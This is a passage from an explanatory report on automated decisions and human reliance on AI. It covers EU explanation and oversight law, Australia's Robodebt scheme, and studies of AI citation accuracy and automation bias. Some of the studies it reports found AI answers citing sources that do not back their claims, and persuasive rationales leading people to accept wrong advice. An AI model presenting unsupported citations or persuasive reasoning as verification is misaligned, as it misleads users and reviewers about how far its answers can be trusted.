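If the Austrian court confirms the mismatch in CK's case, Dun & Bradstreet must also explain why the good result it told her about differed from the one behind the refusal. The mismatch was easy to spot because the explanation contradicted the decision, but a consistent explanation would be harder to challenge. Suppose the company had truthfully told CK that she failed because of her address. EU law would allow her to check the address, give her side and ask for a person to review the case. But someone would still have to decide whether an address is a good reason to refuse a €10 contract, because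 the explanation would not show that.

These rights apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing, but a 2023 CJEU ruling extends them to some advice given to a human. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the business that receives it "draws strongly" on it. A bank therefore can't avoid the rule just by having a clerk who always follows the score make the final decision.

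### The AI Act's two duties

The EU's AI Act also covers decisions in which a person plays a larger part. *Article 86* (AI Act Service Desk) gives people the right to ask the organisation that made a decision for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in one of the Act's annexes, in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, but applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

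*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the consumer organisation BEUC, argues that these explanations must be good enough for people to challenge a decision. The legal article doesn't spell that out, so a company might try to provide only a list of factors. The antibiotic patient probably wouldn't be covered at all, because AI in medical devices falls under a different annex.

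Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, according to the text in DATUREX's *Art. 14 AI Act*. Those people must also be able to understand what the system can and cannot do and to stay aware of automation bias, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. *Automation bias in the AI Act* finds this duty of awareness hard to enforce and argues that the Act focuses too much on developers and too little on design and context as causes of the bias.

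A bank could meet Article 14 with a well-designed screen and a trained supervisor, but the supervisor might still approve a recommendation that was persuasive and wrong. The explanation required by Article 86 would help the applicant afterwards if it included something she knew to be false.

The two duties start at different times. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed many of the Act's rules, but not Article 86. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that the remaining provisions apply from 2 August 2026.

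| Duty | Date |
|---|---|
| Right to an explanation (Article 86) | 2 August 2026 |
| Human oversight of stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| Human oversight of AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones | 2 August 2030 |

The right to an explanation under Article 86 may not apply in practice from its official start date, because the provisions that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed to December 2027. The amended Act also leaves out most systems that were on the market before the new dates, unless their design later changes significantly. A bank could therefore argue that it doesn't have to give anyone an Article 86 explanation yet, and perhaps won't for years if it keeps its old system. A court might disagree, since the EU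 chose not to postpone the article itself.

### Robodebt

For about four years, an Australian law that required a correct result failed to stop the scheme known as Robodebt, even though such a law ought to be the best protection against well-argued mistakes.

Australian unemployment and student benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, and people owe money back only if the government overpaid them. From 2015 the government compared the earnings people had reported with their annual income in tax records. If the two didn't match, people had to explain why, sometimes with payslips that were years old. If they couldn't, the system often spread the annual figure evenly over the year and calculated a debt from the average.

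Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no earnings. Her tax record shows A$13,000, which the system spreads over 26 fortnights to get A$500 each. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight (a simplified version of the real rules), the system calculates that she was overpaid A$200 in each of her 13 fortnights on benefits and bills her A$2,600, although she owes nothing.

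The calculation was far simpler than modern AI, but the debt looked well supported. The income figure was genuine and came from her employer. The department had invited her to respond and recorded that she hadn't proved the debt wrong. In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, criticised how the department communicated with people but accepted that the debts were accurate on the information the department had.

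Government lawyers warned in 2014, before the Robodebt scheme started, that its use of income averaging did not fit the law. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reported in July 2023 that officials had misled the Ombudsman, and it called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

From 2017, members of the tribunal that reviews benefit decisions ruled in individual cases that average income could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, and it kept averaging because the rulings were unpublished and did not bind it in other cases. In November 2019, in a lawsuit brought by Deanna Amato, the government finally conceded that average income alone was not enough. A Federal Court judge later found that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.73 billion from about 433,000 people.

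So the rule was right, but it worked only for people who knew enough to challenge the debt and persisted. Better-written letters might have made things worse, since a polite explanation with a link to the tax record would have persuaded more people to pay. Following the FDA's advice to flag missing data would have been more useful, because the department would have told the woman that it had no record of her earnings in those 13 fortnights and had assumed A$500 in each.

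## Do citations help people tell right AI answers from wrong ones?

A citation in an AI answer can make a wrong recommendation more persuasive, as a link to the tax record might have done for a false Robodebt bill, but it can also help the reader catch the mistake. The effect depends partly on whether the source supports the answer and partly on how readers use it.

### Two ways to count

In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) had people check the answers of four AI search engines against the cited web pages. They measured citation recall, the share of an answer's factual statements that are fully supported by their citations, and citation precision, the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to.

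Suppose the physician in the antibiotic case gets an answer with four statements and three citations:

| Statement | Cited page | Does the page back it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Some young accident victims clear this drug unusually fast. | A, a review article | Yes |
| 2. Hospital policy allows 2 grams when clearance is fast. | B, the policy | Yes |
| 3. Too much of the drug can cause seizures. | C, a leaflet about a different antibiotic | No |
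| 4. This patient's kidneys clear the drug fast. | None | |

Citations support two of the four statements, so recall is 50%. Two of the three citations support their statements, so precision is 67%. If the developer deletes the link to page C, precision rises to 100% and recall stays at 50%. If the developer attaches all three pages to every statement, recall cannot fall, but precision drops to about 17% because only 2 of the 12 citations support their statements.

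Whether 2 grams is the right dose depends on statement 4, which has no citation. Both numbers give that statement no more weight than the other three, and neither shows whether the dose is right.

*How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) automates this kind of check for medical answers with a method called SourceCheckup. A language model splits an answer into statements and compares each one with every source in the answer, which would take 12 comparisons for the antibiotic answer. This is more lenient, because SourceCheckup would count statement 3 as backed if page B happened to mention seizures, even though the statement's own link is useless. But Wu and colleagues also apply a stricter standard by reporting the share of answers in which every statement has backing, and the antibiotic answer would fail it. On a sample of 284 pairs of statements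 and sources, SourceCheckup's verdicts matched the majority view of three doctors 88% of the time.

Early AI citations were often unreliable. In 2023, Liu and colleagues found that, on average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences in AI answers, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to. Answers that people rated as more helpful tended to have less accurate citations. When Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4 with web search in early 2024, about 30% of its statements were not supported by the sources it cited, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one unsupported statement. Models without web search did worse, and only 40–70% of their links led to a real page.

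### How well current systems do

AI models now rarely cite dead links, but they still often cite pages that don't support their claims. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models search the web and write research reports. Among the leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and more than 80% of the pages were on topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. Newer models weren't always better. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest, at 77%, while its successor, Opus 4.6, scored 54%.

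Models' citations became less reliable when the models were allowed to search more. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool use from 2 steps to 150, the share of claims supported by their cited sources fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were still on topic. The researchers suspect that models mix up their sources when they have many to combine. If so, a longer list of references may indicate less reliable citations, although most readers would probably find it reassuring.

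Their scoring was strict. The language model that did the judging counted uncertain cases as failures. It also treated a citation at the end of a passage as covering every uncited sentence before it, which penalises answers where the citation was meant only for the last sentence. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports different figures from other tests. The citation accuracy of research tools ranged from 78% to 94% on one set of tasks, and the best system scored 65% for citation quality on another.

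The most recent measurement covers Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that billions of people see at the top of search results. For *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026. They estimate that the cited pages backed 57% of the statements they could check, with a margin of about 11 or 12 points either way. Of all statements, 21% were factual claims with no citation. In one case, when a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, the overview said to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended.

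Overviews were also more likely to cite no sources when a poor answer could do more harm. This happened for 17.6% of the questions the researchers classed as high-risk and 6.4% of the low-risk ones.

### Are well-supported answers more often right?

Citation support had essentially no relationship with accuracy or completeness (correlation 0.01) when Agnoli and colleagues graded the overviews against physicians' lists of what each answer should and should not contain. Overviews without citations scored 40.4% on these criteria, and those with citations scored 39.2%. Citations therefore would not have helped a reader who didn't know the subject pick out the better overviews.

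One reason may be that 89% of the accuracy points the overviews lost were for things they left out. Citation support covers only what an answer includes. An answer about the antibiotic could have perfect citations for every sentence and still fail to mention seizures.

Whether an answer has citations is an even weaker guide to whether it is right. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared six chatbots on questions about the news. Gemini 3 Pro cited sources least often but was third in accuracy, while GPT-5 cited second most often and was fifth in accuracy. With only six chatbots, the comparison could easily miss a real relationship between citation and accuracy.

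Some studies find that statements with relevant citations are more likely to be true. Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, had medical experts check which retrieved passages two older models cited and whether the models' statements were true. Fewer than half of the cited passages were relevant, meaning they contained a fact needed for a good answer. For the small model Llama-3.1-8B, 94.0% of statements that cited a relevant passage were true, compared with 85.3% of those that cited an irrelevant one. The gap was much smaller for the stronger GPT-4o (97.1% compared with 95.2%). So citation quality may be most useful for spotting errors in weak models, which make more of them.

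### 46 physicians and 736 decisions

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues studied what physicians do after reading the citations. Their system, CORA, searches guidelines and a textbook on skin disease, searches again if it hasn't found enough, and answers from the ten best passages. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions.

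For each question, the physician first answered alone. She then saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited, but nobody told her whether the answer was right. She marked each passage as supporting CORA's answer or not, and decided whether to change her own answer.

The 46 physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Accuracy improved for 37 physicians, stayed the same for 8 and fell for 1.

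Citations helped distinguish CORA's right answers from its wrong ones. Three physicians rated the citations for each of 192 questions. CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions for which at least two physicians saw a supportive citation, and on 65.8% of the others. The result for Google's overviews was very different. CORA searched a small, trusted library instead of the open web, and the study used only questions for which CORA classed its evidence as sufficient. Each question also had one right answer, so CORA could not lose points for leaving something out.

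To see how physicians handled disagreement, Chanda and colleagues used two measures of appropriate reliance:

- *Relative AI reliance* covers cases in which the physician starts out wrong and the AI is right. It is the share of these in which she switches to the AI's answer. In the study this was 110 of 171, or 64.3%.
- *Relative self-reliance* covers cases in which the physician starts out right and the AI is wrong. It is the share of these in which she keeps her own answer. In the study this was 31 of 48, or 64.6%.

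A perfect user would score 100% on both. Someone who always obeyed the AI would score 100% on relative AI reliance and 0% on relative self-reliance. (The 48 cases account for 17 of the 23 spoiled answers. In the other six, the physician and CORA had agreed on the right answer and she changed hers anyway.)

The two overall scores are nearly equal, but they hide a large difference between cases in which the physician thought a citation supported CORA and cases in which she didn't:

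| | She saw a supportive citation | She saw none |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong: she switched | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| CORA wrong, physician right: she kept her answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians almost always resisted wrong advice when they saw no support for it, but when they thought a citation supported the wrong advice, they gave up a right answer in 15 of 23 cases.

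### Is the trade worth it?

Suppose that seeing a supportive citation is what causes these differences, and that a developer could make every answer look well supported, whether it was right or wrong. Physicians would adopt right advice 42.9 points more often and resist wrong advice 57.2 points less often. Let R be the number of conflicts in which the AI is right and the physician wrong, and W the number in which it is the other way round. The citations then do more good than harm if

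0.429R > 0.572W,

which means that R must be more than about 1.33 times W, or four to three. The study had 171 such conflicts against 48, a ratio of about 3.6. On those numbers, the citations would produce about 73 extra corrections and 27 extra mistakes.

This counts both kinds of error equally. If giving up a right answer did more than about 2.7 times as much harm as sticking to a wrong one, the citations would do more harm than good.

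The ratio also depends on who is using the system. CORA was right in 87.5% of the 736 decisions, so physicians who always followed its advice would have beaten the 82.6% they achieved. But a specialist who is right 90% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated to CORA's, would be wrong when CORA was right in 10% × 87.5% = 8.75% of cases, and right when CORA was wrong in 90% × 12.5% = 11.25%. That is a ratio of about 0.8, well below four to three. If she reacted to citations as the physicians in the study did, supportive ones would make her less accurate.

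All of this arithmetic assumes that the quality of the citations affected the physicians' decisions, which the study can't confirm. The physicians judged whether a citation was supportive after they had seen CORA's answer, and nobody assigned good and bad citations at random. A physician who already doubts her own answer may read a passage generously, while one who is sure of herself may look for faults in it. In either case, her rating would partly reflect a decision she had almost made. Easy and hard questions could also differ in both citation quality and physicians' confidence.

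The groups that received wrong advice were also small, at 23 and 25 decisions, so the true rate of resisting it could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 53% with a supportive citation and from 79% to 100% without one. These ranges don't overlap, so the difference is probably real, but 57 points is a rough estimate of its size.

CORA ran on an older model, Llama-4 Scout, which the researchers chose because a clinic could run it on its own computers. CORA was right about 87% of the time with this model and 93% with GPT-5 on the larger set of questions from which the researchers drew the study's 320. A stronger model would give physicians fewer wrong answers to resist, but its remaining errors might look better supported, in which case physicians would catch fewer of them.

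Finally, the study had no group that saw CORA's answers without citations, and no group that simply reconsidered the question. Some of the 11.8-point improvement may have come from considering the question a second time.

### Adding, removing and faking citations

In a randomised experiment, Li and Aral (2025, *Human Trust in AI Search*) showed 4,927 American adults AI answers to questions about subjects such as inflation and vaccines. People who saw reference links trusted the answers more, and were more willing to share them, than people who saw the same answers without links. The links had the same effect whether or not they were valid. The effect was stronger among people without a college degree.

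Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own. Each person saw answers with no citations, one or five. The citations were relevant search results for some people and came from somebody else's questions for others. Average trust on a ten-point scale was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, so citations beyond the first added almost nothing.

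In this experiment, relevant citations raised trust by about 0.39 points and random ones by only about 0.13, after adjusting for factors such as age and education. The difference from Li and Aral's result may arise because Ding's participants could see a link's address by moving the mouse over it. A link to a cooking site for a question about the moon would look odd at once, whereas a broken link usually looks fine until somebody clicks it.

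Both experiments measured trust, but more trust is good only if the answer is right. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured how people responded to right and wrong answers. They gave 308 people eight difficult yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. An AI called Theta answered half of them correctly, but participants didn't know this. Some answers came with three real, relevant links to pages that were mostly accurate.

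| Share who agreed with Theta | No links | With links |
|---|---|---|
| Theta was right | 67.2% | 73.4% |
| Theta was wrong | 78.2% | 68.2% |

(These are the results for answers without a written explanation. Agreement with wrong answers started out higher because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.)

Links made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, probably because the linked pages were accurate whether or not Theta was. When Theta was wrong, the pages often contradicted it, and 45 participants wrote that they had gone against Theta because its answer conflicted with the sources.

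But the improvement was modest, and people who had links still agreed with more than two thirds of the wrong answers. One explanation is that 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong, participants found the right answer only 37.0% of the time even if they clicked, compared with 24.2% if they had links but didn't click. Participants chose whether to click, so some of this gap may reflect how careful they already were.

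### Hardly anyone looks

People open sources far less often at home than in experiments. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed the web browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They found that people clicked a source cited in an AI Overview in about 1% of visits to search pages that had an overview. The figure isn't exact, because the researchers counted only the first three sources and reconstructed the search pages a few weeks later, but only a very large error would change the conclusion.

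People check citations more often when somebody is paying or watching them. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, participants moved the mouse over a citation for about 10% of the answers that had one. Participants in the study by Kim and colleagues opened a link about 26% of the time. In an earlier study by the same team, 16 people described their thoughts to a researcher while using ChatGPT, and the rate was 64%.

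A physician who may have to explain a dose to a review panel has more reason to check citations than someone searching at home. In interviews for *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, doctors in the United States and the Netherlands described checking the references that AI tools gave them, and one preferred the AI search engine Perplexity because it shows its sources. The doctors said this gave them a sense of security, but the dermatology study suggests that it is sometimes misplaced. Physicians in that study had to rate every passage, with the relevant sentences already highlighted, and they still gave up right answers when a passage seemed to support a wrong one.

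### When a citation enables checking

A citation can help readers catch a wrong answer only if the source contradicts it. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the cited pages gave the correct population of Brazil whatever answer Theta gave, so they contradicted any wrong one. A source is much less likely to contradict a wrong answer if the model chose the answer first and then searched for a source that matched it.

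*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article about AI and health misinformation, distinguishes between whether a source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's situation. A lawyer who looks up an invented case finds out in seconds that it doesn't exist. Checking whether a source supports a claim takes reading and some expertise. Judging whether it is adequate for the user's situation may depend on facts that aren't in the source.

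Chanda and colleagues argue that when CORA was wrong, no source could truly have supported its answer. That may be true for exam questions, but it isn't always true for real patients. The hospital's guideline does support 1 gram of the antibiotic, even though that is the wrong dose for the accident victim. Opening a link to it will make a physician more confident in the wrong dose.

A link to his kidney test would help her more than citations to five articles about the drug, because the test would show whether he has fast clearance. She could check it in a few seconds, and she could also use the name and date at the top to see whether the system had read another patient's result.

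Even a good link helps little if few people open it. Suppose users open the source for 10 of every 100 wrong answers and notice the problem in half of those. They catch 5 mistakes and miss 95, many of which look more trustworthy because they have a citation. Developers could help users catch more by showing the sentence or test result that the recommendation depends on next to it, so that nobody has to click.

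## Do explanations and human review stop people from following wrong AI advice?

A physician who sees the kidney test beside the recommended dose has a good chance of noticing a mistake. Organisations more often rely on having the system explain its advice in words and requiring a person to approve the result. Both safeguards depend on that person noticing when the advice is wrong, which people in experiments often fail to do.

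### Three experiments, three rates

The best-known figures come from *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen et al., 2023), in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast scan looks. Each mammogram came with a rating from what the radiologists believed was an AI system. The researchers had chosen these ratings themselves, making the first ten correct to establish trust and 12 of the other 40 wrong.

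| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The experiment is old by the standards of AI research, but it used no real AI that could have become outdated. Its main weakness is that nobody read the mammograms without suggestions, so part of each gap may be due to right suggestions helping rather than wrong ones doing harm. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in diagnosis, adds that 12 errors in 40 is a far higher error rate than that of systems in clinical use.

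*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial from 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI, which covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six suggestions. These physicians averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who got error-free suggestions. Since everyone had taken the course, the trial can't show whether the course helped.

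*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports the lowest rate, about 7%. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with estimates from a working AI program. One kind of DNA test needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%. The 7% is the share of AI-assisted estimates in which an expert who had been right alone switched to the wrong side when the AI's estimate was also on the wrong side. Overall, the AI made the experts more accurate.

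### Why the rates differ so much

Rosbach and colleagues' 7% is a share of all the AI-assisted estimates, including those in which the AI was right and could not mislead anyone. In the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one 17 times, which is 2% of all 736 decisions but 35% of the 48 in which the physician started out right and the AI was wrong. The 7% would also be higher, perhaps much higher, if it were a share of only the cases in which the AI could mislead someone.

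Dratsch and colleagues did calculate their error rate from only the cases with wrong AI suggestions, but that rate includes mammograms that the radiologists would have misread anyway. Even when the suggestions were right, the radiologists misread about a fifth of the mammograms.

The Pakistani result, an 11.6-point loss, is an average over cases with sound and flawed suggestions. If all of the loss came from the three flawed cases, physicians lost about 23 points on each. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT. If the others were unaffected, those who consulted it lost about 33 points per flawed case. The comparison group received error-free advice, so part of the loss may come from missing good advice rather than following bad advice.

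There is no single rate of automation bias. A hospital would need to know how often the system is wrong, how often its physicians then abandon a correct judgment, and how this affects patients. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a false computer diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, in a quarter of cases. In 10%, patients received unnecessary drugs.

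Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed to either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy to a similar extent in both cases, so the fact that advice comes from an AI may not be the main problem.

### Two experiments on explanations

Explanations are a popular remedy. The EU's AI Act and South Korea's AI law both require them for some systems, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *AI Explainability*. The results of two large experiments seem to conflict on whether explanations help the person deciding.

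The first took place at MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with a social purpose. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), Lane, Boussioux and colleagues had 228 people screen 48 real entries to a global health competition. The screeners made 3,002 decisions, either alone, with a recommendation from the language model GPT-4 to pass or fail the entry, or with the recommendation and a written rationale.

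The rationales made people follow the AI more often but did not lead to better decisions than recommendations alone. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (2025), an earlier paper on the experiment, reports that when the AI failed an entry on subjective criteria, which call for personal judgment, screeners followed it 12 percentage points more often if it gave a rationale. The rationale made no difference when the AI failed an entry on factual criteria.

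A newer version of the paper is less favourable to rationales. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports that screeners made better decisions with bare AI recommendations than they did unaided, but not with recommendations that came with rationales. The rationales led screeners to reject more entries that an independent expert panel would have kept. In the 2025 version, both kinds of AI help had improved on unaided screening, so the size of the harm is unsettled. The panel could also have been wrong, since nobody knows which of the rejected projects would have succeeded.

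The second experiment came out in favour of explanations. For *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases each, for a total of 2,020 assessments. Each case had a short description and at least one scan, and the radiologists typed in a diagnosis. One group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's answer in one of three formats:

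| What the radiologists saw | Cases the model got right (of 20) | Accuracy compared with no AI | How often they followed the model when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| An answer with little or no explanation | 15 | +5.0 points | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, most likely first | 13 | +2.5 points | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 16 | +12.2 points | 30% |

(For the list, the second and fourth columns refer to the first diagnosis on it. The ranges cover cases in which the accompanying explanation was correct and cases in which it was not.)

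Only the step-by-step group was clearly more accurate than the group without AI. Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped radiologists judge whether to believe the model.

### What did the reasoning do?

The last column of the table doesn't fit that account very well. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong answers about as often as those who saw almost no explanation. Compared with a bare answer, the reasoning mostly made them more willing to accept right answers, which they did 91–94% of the time instead of 81–90%.

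The model was also right more often when it wrote out its reasoning, because language models tend to do better on hard problems when they work through the steps. Suppose radiologists adopt 91% of the model's right answers and still find the correct diagnosis in 30% of the cases it gets wrong (the 30% is invented). One extra right answer in 20 cases, or 5 in 100, would raise their accuracy by about 5 × (0.91 − 0.30) = 3 points. The step-by-step group beat the bare-answer group by 7.2 points, so a large part of its advantage could come from better advice rather than better use of it.

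Spitzer and colleagues checked this in two ways. Reasoning still had an advantage after they adjusted statistically for whether the answers and explanations were correct. But when they kept only the cases where the AI did equally well in all three formats, reasoning had no significant effect. Accuracy was 94.0% with reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the bare answer. They note that the second check excludes the cases where AI support made the biggest difference. The advantage of reasoning over a bare answer may therefore be real, but it is much less certain than the advantage over no AI.

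The result for lists is more worrying because a list of possibilities looks like a cautious way to give advice. The FDA used to expect such a list from exempt software. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that radiologists stop looking for a sixth diagnosis because the five named ones seem like a complete set. However, the model got different cases wrong in different formats, so some of the extra errors with lists may reflect harder cases.

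The two experiments disagree less than their headlines suggest when explanations are compared with bare recommendations. In both, explanations made people accept more of the AI's advice, and neither shows that explanations helped people reject wrong advice. As with citations, accepting more advice improves decisions only if the AI is better than the person on the decisions it changes.

In the question-answering experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, which also tested links to sources, written explanations made people rely more on the AI's answers, whether those answers were right or wrong.

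### Time pressure and expertise

Time pressure may also explain the different results. Lane and colleagues connect their result to the mental load of screening many entries quickly, while the radiologists had no time limit. Rosbach and colleagues tested time pressure by limiting the time for half of their images. The experts did not abandon correct judgments more often when rushed, but they relied more on the AI, and when it misled them, their estimates were further from the truth. The experiment included no written explanations, so it can't show whether they persuade people more easily under time pressure.

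Experience offers some protection. When the AI's suggestion was wrong in the mammography experiment, very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but they were still wrong more than half the time. Rosbach and colleagues also found that more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI.

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation of breast imaging with 20 residents, reports lower odds of automation bias among senior residents than junior ones, with an odds ratio of 0.09. If a junior resident had a 50% chance of showing automation bias, a senior one would have a chance of about 8%. The study had so few residents that the true effect could be much smaller.

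Expertise doesn't explain why the two explanation experiments had different results, because rationales influenced experts and non-experts about equally in Lane and colleagues' experiment. But Lane and colleagues counted people as experts if they worked for MIT Solve, sponsored it or reviewed for it, and such people may know little about, say, malaria testing. Radiologists are experts in a stricter sense, and they could compare each step of the model's reasoning with the scan.

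### The cost of checking

People may follow wrong advice because checking it takes more effort than they think it is worth. Let p be the physician's estimate of the chance that a recommended dose is wrong, L the time she would give up to avoid prescribing a wrong dose, and c the time it takes to check. If a check always reveals a mistake, it is worth making when

p × L > c.

Suppose she thinks the system is wrong 5% of the time, and she would give up two hours to avoid a wrong dose. She should then be willing to spend up to 0.05 × 120 = 6 minutes checking. So she opens a kidney test result, which takes ten seconds, but doesn't reread the whole chart, which takes ten minutes.

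If the system improves until it is wrong only 0.5% of the time, her limit falls to 36 seconds. She makes fewer mistakes, but because she checks less, she catches a smaller share of the system's remaining mistakes. That may be reasonable from her point of view, since other patients also need her time.

An explanation can also affect the formula in two ways. A link to the test makes checking more likely by lowering c. A fluent paragraph about trauma and kidney function may make checking less likely by lowering her estimate of p, even if the system is no more reliable than before. Lane and colleagues, in the newest version of their paper as quoted by Wright, describe the second effect as "substituting persuasive text for independent verification".

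In 2023, Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the role of effort in five experiments with 731 people who worked on mazes with an AI's help. Explanations reduced reliance on the AI's wrong answers on hard mazes, where people would otherwise have had to work through the whole maze, but not on easy ones. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation was easier to use and when more money was at stake.

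### Explanations that work like a path through a maze

In *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves a decision only as far as it lets the person verify the answer. Suppose an AI is asked whether a maze has a way out. If it answers only "yes", the person has to trust it or solve the maze herself. If it highlights a path, she can check whether the path crosses a wall. She can then accept the answers that pass and spend her effort on those that don't, so she can do better than the AI even if the AI is more accurate than she is alone.

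Fok and Weld reviewed 29 tests of explanations to see when a person with AI did better than either alone. This happened in all five tests where the explanation let people verify the answer. In the other 24, most explanations described how the model had reached its answer, for instance by highlighting the words that influenced it most. People with AI did better than either alone in only three of these, and in those three they did just as well when given just the AI's answer and a confidence score.

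The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known. The five successes also involved tasks such as mazes and trivia questions, where a person can check the answer on the spot. By contrast, nothing in a defendant's file can confirm a prediction about whether they will reoffend.

In the maze, a highlighted path can prove that there is a way out, but the AI has no path to show if it answers that there is none. Many kinds of advice have the same limit. One test result can establish that a patient's kidneys clear a drug fast, but a physician has to read the whole chart to check the claim that nothing in it suggests unusual kidneys.

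Later evidence mostly agrees that ease of checking matters. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education, reports that people defer more to AI as its output gets harder to corroborate. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contained statements that contradicted each other. Reasoning can expose an error in this way, but it has to contain a visible flaw. (A model can also write consistent reasoning for a wrong answer.)

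Lane and colleagues' mouse-tracking data suggest the same thing. When the AI rejected an entry on factual grounds, screeners who clicked around more were more likely to overrule it, especially if the AI had given a rationale. They may have found problems by clicking, or they may already have been sceptical and looking for reasons to disagree. Since nobody told them how much to click, the data can't show which explanation is right.

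### When the system flags nothing

An explanation can't help with a problem the system doesn't mention. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British readers examined 60 breast scans with and without AI prompts. On cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

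The antibiotic system could fail in the same way. If it warns of fast clearance in some patients, physicians may come to treat the absence of a warning as evidence that the kidneys are normal. The young accident victim would then get 1 gram, and no one would have seen a recommendation to question.

### The case against required sign-off

Many rules require a person to approve what an AI system recommends. Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, examined 41 policies on human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people generally cannot provide the oversight these policies require, because they don't reliably recognise when an algorithm is wrong.

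His larger objection is that the policies can make things worse. An agency that wants to use a risk score with known flaws can tell critics that an official makes the final decision. Her presence makes the score acceptable, even if she almost never overrules it or does so in the wrong cases. Critics then argue about how to train her instead of whether the agency should use the score. The Wisconsin ruling in *Loomis* similarly allowed judges to see a secret risk score as long as they had other reasons for the sentence.

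In a 2019 paper on accidents involving automated systems, Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist of technology, coined the term "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the nearest human operator similarly absorbs the blame for an accident, even when the operator had little control over what happened, and so protects the system and its makers.

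One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots had to fly by hand in confusing conditions. They made serious mistakes, but they also worked in a system where the automation did most of the flying and left them to handle the rare emergencies.

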